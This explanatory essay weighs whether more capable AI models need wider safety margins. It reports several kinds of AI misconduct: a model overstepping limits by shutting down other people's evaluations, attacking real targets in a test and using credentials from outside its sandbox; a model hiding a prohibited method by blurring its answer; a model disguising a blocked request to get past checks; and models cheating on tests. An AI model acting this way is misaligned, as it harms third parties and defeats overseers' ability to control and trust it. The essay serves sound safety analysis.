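The argument assumes that the model is more careful than its predecessors on any given task, and that people give it harder tasks, more access and less supervision. It also assumes that these changes in use add more risk than the extra care removes. Anthropic had evidence for the first two assumptions from its tests and its own use of the model, but gave no figures for the third.

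Suppose a hard climb is 20 times as dangerous as an easy one for any leader, and the seasoned guide has a fifth as many accidents as the novice on any given climb.

| Chance of an accident | Easy climb | Hard climb |
|---|---|---|
| Novice guide | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Seasoned guide | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250 |

If the novice leads only easy climbs and the seasoned guide only hard ones, the guide's clients are four times as likely to have an accident as the novice's. Her clients face more risk than his whenever the danger of the work grows by a larger factor than her care reduces it. The total harm also rises if she leads more climbs or her accidents are worse.

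The novice would still be the wrong guide for the hard climb, because he would have five times as many accidents on it. The seasoned guide makes clients safer if they would attempt that climb anyway. But if they attempt it only because a guide with her skill is available, they face a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

Anthropic described the same effect with AI. A more capable model does more harm when it acts badly, gets less supervision, and tends to solve problems in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation on a shared server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. A model without that access could have made the same reasoning mistake without doing any damage.

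The evidence that the model was more careful also had a gap. Anthropic's automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents occurred, so in effect they tested the model mostly under easier conditions. When the company first let its staff use early versions, it did not know how risky they were.

### What later models did

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Behaviour did not improve further with the next model, Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic found it roughly comparable in alignment tests to Opus 4.8, from its less capable Opus line.

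Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes Mythos 5's attacks on real people during the AISI test in July. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents like this had made the company less certain.

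The guide analogy explains only part of this rise. Mythos 5 had dangerous access during the test, but it was also less careful than its developers had hoped.

Mythos 5.2 did much better in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. So a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time.

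*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task and puts something that would help just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is more than twelvefold. If people gave Mythos 5.2 four times as many tasks as Mythos 5, and each failure did three times as much harm, nearly all of that gain would be lost. The sandbox test doesn't measure the number of tasks or the harm per failure. Its scenarios are also unusually tempting, and Mythos 5.2 more often suspects it is being tested, so the rates in real use may be quite different. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, the same level as in September.

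### The case for a narrower margin

Wide margins have drawbacks. Anthropic runs filters on its Fable models, the generally available versions of Mythos, to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When Fable 5.1 was found to be better at hacking than earlier models, the company chose what it called a "wider safety margin" and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests. For example, someone trying to fix a weakness in their own software might get no help.

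Two months later, according to Pogorelec, the filters on Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says they protect just as well. If so, the company could narrow the margin for the same reason Stromeyer could with his more uniform steel. But the gain came from filters that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, not from trusting a more capable model to refuse the harmful ones by itself.

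A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes through misunderstanding. If someone asks a weak model to delete old files, it may look only at their dates and remove a contract that is still in force. A stronger one may recognise the contract, ask about it and make a backup first. It can also notice a mistake halfway through and correct it. If the task and the model's access stay the same, these abilities are a good reason to supervise it less closely.

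Some bad behaviour in sandboxes may come from the same sort of misunderstanding. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, could reduce how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. An agent that understands rules well can follow them in situations nobody described in advance, at least if it gives them enough weight.

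Capable models can also check other systems on a scale that people can't. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for cases of unauthorised access to real computers (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 400 working years. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

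But Claude was checking the work of Claude models, so it may have overlooked some of the same things they did. An earlier search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed a set of records involving internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem from the number of records, though AI checking is still useful because without it nobody would have read most of them.

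### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

All these advantages concern how well a model carries out a task, so they do not help if it is pursuing the wrong goal. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees instead of 20, a precise thermostat will keep the room at 30 more reliably than a poor one, which might sometimes let the room cool down.

Self-correction has the same limit. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that a system will correct itself towards whatever goal its training gave it. If developers want an AI to promote human flourishing but train it on a slightly different goal, it may get steadily better at pursuing that other goal and resist attempts to change it.

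The known incidents fall between poor execution and a wrong goal. Anthropic was fairly confident that early versions of Mythos Preview were trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, and had no unrelated hidden aim. In one case, a version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method the instructions prohibited. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that this answer shouldn't be too accurate, because that would look suspicious. A less capable model might have given an answer precise enough to reveal what it had done.

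Another early version tried to start a process with more permissions than it should have had. An automatic check stopped it, and the model acknowledged that the check was right. It then disguised the request and tried again, and another check stopped that too. The model already understood the rule, so a better understanding of instructions would not have prevented this. The checks did prevent it, but they work only as long as the model isn't clever enough to get around them.

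Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the later hacking incidents in a similar way. Apart from security failures, it cites motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. More skill makes both worse, because a better reasoner can find more convincing excuses and a better hacker can do more damage.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that such faults will become more serious. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. Its explanation for the rising risk overlaps with Anthropic's, but the two differ on how often a capable model will behave badly.

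| | Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Redwood on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to act badly | Lower than in earlier models | Serious misalignment becomes more likely |
| Use and access | More autonomy, less supervision | Fully autonomous work on a massive scale |
| Harm from bad actions | Greater, especially through hacking | Greater, and the AI may escape control |

Redwood expects worse goals mainly because of *opaque reasoning*, which takes place inside the model rather than in text people can read. A model that can plan this way could deceive its developers without leaving a trace that would let them find and correct the deception. Training on long tasks might add to the problem.

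Redwood also roughly estimates the total risk. If developers took no special measures against hidden misalignment and AI made AI research three times as fast, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance that AI takes over the world. At ten times the speed it would be about 5%, and if AI could just about do all the research by itself, 25%. Since 5% is twenty times 0.25%, safety measures that removed four fifths of the risk at the higher speed would still leave four times the risk at the lower one. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they depend heavily on how much future models reason out of sight.

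The two views may be compatible, because they concern different models. Mythos Preview might be better aligned than its predecessors, while a much more capable successor might be worse aligned. Behaviour improved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, which is some evidence that it doesn't have to get worse as capability increases. But a test of that kind would probably not detect a model that behaved well in order to deceive its developers.

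### The narrow gap in a nuclear reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, they compare the problem to that of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago in 1942.

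When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of further atoms that each split atom causes to split. The reaction dies out if this factor stays below 1 and grows if it stays above 1. Most of the neutrons come out immediately, but about 0.65% appear only seconds or minutes later. Until the factor reaches about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows. Beyond that point, which engineers call *prompt criticality*, the immediate neutrons are enough to keep the reaction growing.

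With a factor of 1.001, a typical uranium reactor takes about 57 seconds to multiply its power by 2.7, so its power rises by about 2% in one second. If all the neutrons came out immediately, the same growth would take a tenth of a second, and the power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. The late neutrons slow the growth enough for the operator to correct it in time, just as a longer stick gives someone balancing it more time to react.

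A reactor has to reach a neutron multiplication factor of 1 before it is useful, and 0.65% above that the reaction can run away. The surge of heat can then blow the reactor apart, though it won't explode like an atomic bomb. Fermi took his reactor to 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from 1 to the danger point. Its radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, as he had predicted, and then he shut it down. The reactor had no containment building and few of the other precautions people would now expect. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it was safe because Fermi understood what would happen, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

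Fermi used his skill to stay well away from the limit. He could do this because he knew where the limit was and that the reaction would behave quite differently beyond it. Someone who knew only that earlier, smaller piles of uranium had been harmless might have kept adding to the pile.

The comparison shows that a process can be useful and controllable up to a threshold and neither beyond it, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Physicists could measure how many neutrons came late and calculate the gap, but nobody has measured anything similar for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies is a reason to stop. That is reasonable if there are good grounds to think the threshold exists, but nobody has tested that premise. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book, makes a broader criticism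 of this kind.

Power companies have also run reactors inside this narrow gap for decades, mostly without serious accidents. So the comparison suggests that engineers should work within a narrow margin only if they have a tested theory. Even a good theory can miss something. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as American scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's ingredients would not react.

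### Would there be a second attempt?

People usually learn how much margin they need from accidents and near misses. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that this will not work for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, because the first serious failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

One of his examples is Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. Being able to correct errors quickly does not protect against an error that destroys the means of correction. Developers can retrain a model or shut it down only while they control it, so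 they could do neither after a failure in which they lost control.

Developers can experiment safely only on models too weak to cause such a disaster. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would be honest with a billion. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a mechanical example. The steam pumps of the early eighteenth century stood still and needed no brakes, so long experience with them would not have warned Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot that a vehicle needs them. He built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769, and it is said to have run into a wall.

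*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers can avoid such a leap. They could start with AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take an expert a year and that people can still check. These agents would help build a successor that is reliable on two-year projects, and so on. Each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable one, and the amount of checking would grow with the amount of work.

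On this view, the first agents' goals need only be close enough that the agents do honest work on research tasks similar to those in their training. Nobody would have to trust them with unlimited power. According to the essay, AI takeover is plausible, but near-certainty about it is unjustified.

Suppose it takes ten such doublings to reach superintelligence. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and a failure is never repaired, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. If each generation's chance is 99%, it is about 90%. The odds would be better if each generation could find and repair flaws in the one before, as the essay expects, and worse if a flawed generation hid its flaws from the next.

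A critic in the comments objects that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can often catch this automatically, for instance by checking whether the model changed the tests its code must pass. They have no such check for an argument that a new training method makes AI safer, so the critic thinks the plan requires already having the trustworthy researcher it is supposed to produce. The essay's author replies that the first trustworthy system need not be much smarter than people, or do much more work than people can evaluate.

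Gradual progress alone does not prevent surprises, because a small increase in capability might cross a threshold, as a small change can in a reactor. But a commenter on the steam engine essay points out that a surprise being possible at every step doesn't make one likely. Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky, says the dispute is really about whether enough of what developers learn from weaker models will still hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky assumes it won't, and his critics assume it will. Nobody can test either assumption directly without building the stronger models.

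The recent Claude models offer some indirect evidence. In its April risk update, Anthropic gave its earlier models' good record less weight than before because capability had increased more than in previous releases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The sandbox results then improved more than twelvefold between June's model and November's, which shows that one version's behaviour can be a poor guide to the next one's.

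### How far does a model resemble a guide?

A mountain guide who misjudges a slope may die in the avalanche along with her clients, so she has a strong reason to turn back. After the Munich taxi company made its drivers pay towards repairs, their accident rate fell sharply. A model loses nothing comparable when it deletes a user's files by mistake. Its developer may lose money or customers, but doesn't make each decision.

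In many countries guides also have to qualify, and the licence belongs to a person who will be much the same next season. When a company replaces one model with another, users may call the new model by the same name and give it the same permissions, even though it behaves differently. Anyone who trusted Mythos 5 because Mythos Preview had behaved well was relying on evidence about a different model, like a client who hires one guide because another is licensed.

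Some of the differences favor AI. Developers can run a model on the same task a thousand times to see how often it makes a mistake, and they can read a full record of everything it did. Nobody can do either with a mountain guide. Developers can also withdraw a permission from every copy of a model at once.

But copies of the same model can also fail together, like driverless cars running the same software. If 100 copies led 100 parties onto similar snow slopes and all missed the same sign of danger, the 100 avalanches that followed would overwhelm a rescue service that could cope with one.

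The behavior of real copies is partly correlated. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had 250 attempts to break into part of the Firefox browser, starting from 50 different kinds of crash. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, although each attempt ran separately. In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only nine of its 43 runs. Even so, if ten copies faced that situation independently, each with the same chance of going out of bounds, the probability that at least one would do so is about 90%.

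The four incidents Anthropic found in its records also had a common cause. All happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which told the models they were in a simulation without internet access when they were in fact connected. Four cases in 481 million records is a tiny failure rate overall, but the rate must have been far higher among the few records with that fault. If a company made the same mistake when setting up thousands of agents, it could have many such incidents in a day.

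Shared errors weaken supervision, just as they weaken backup software. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, and a second agent checks its work and catches nine mistakes out of ten. If their errors are independent, a serious mistake gets through in one task in 10,000. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, and the checker misses all of those but still catches nine in ten of the rest, the rate is about one in 1,800. A company that had narrowed its margin based on the first figure would have more than five times as many serious failures as it expected. A person or a different model might catch some of the shared mistakes, though models from different companies may have learned the same misunderstanding from similar data.
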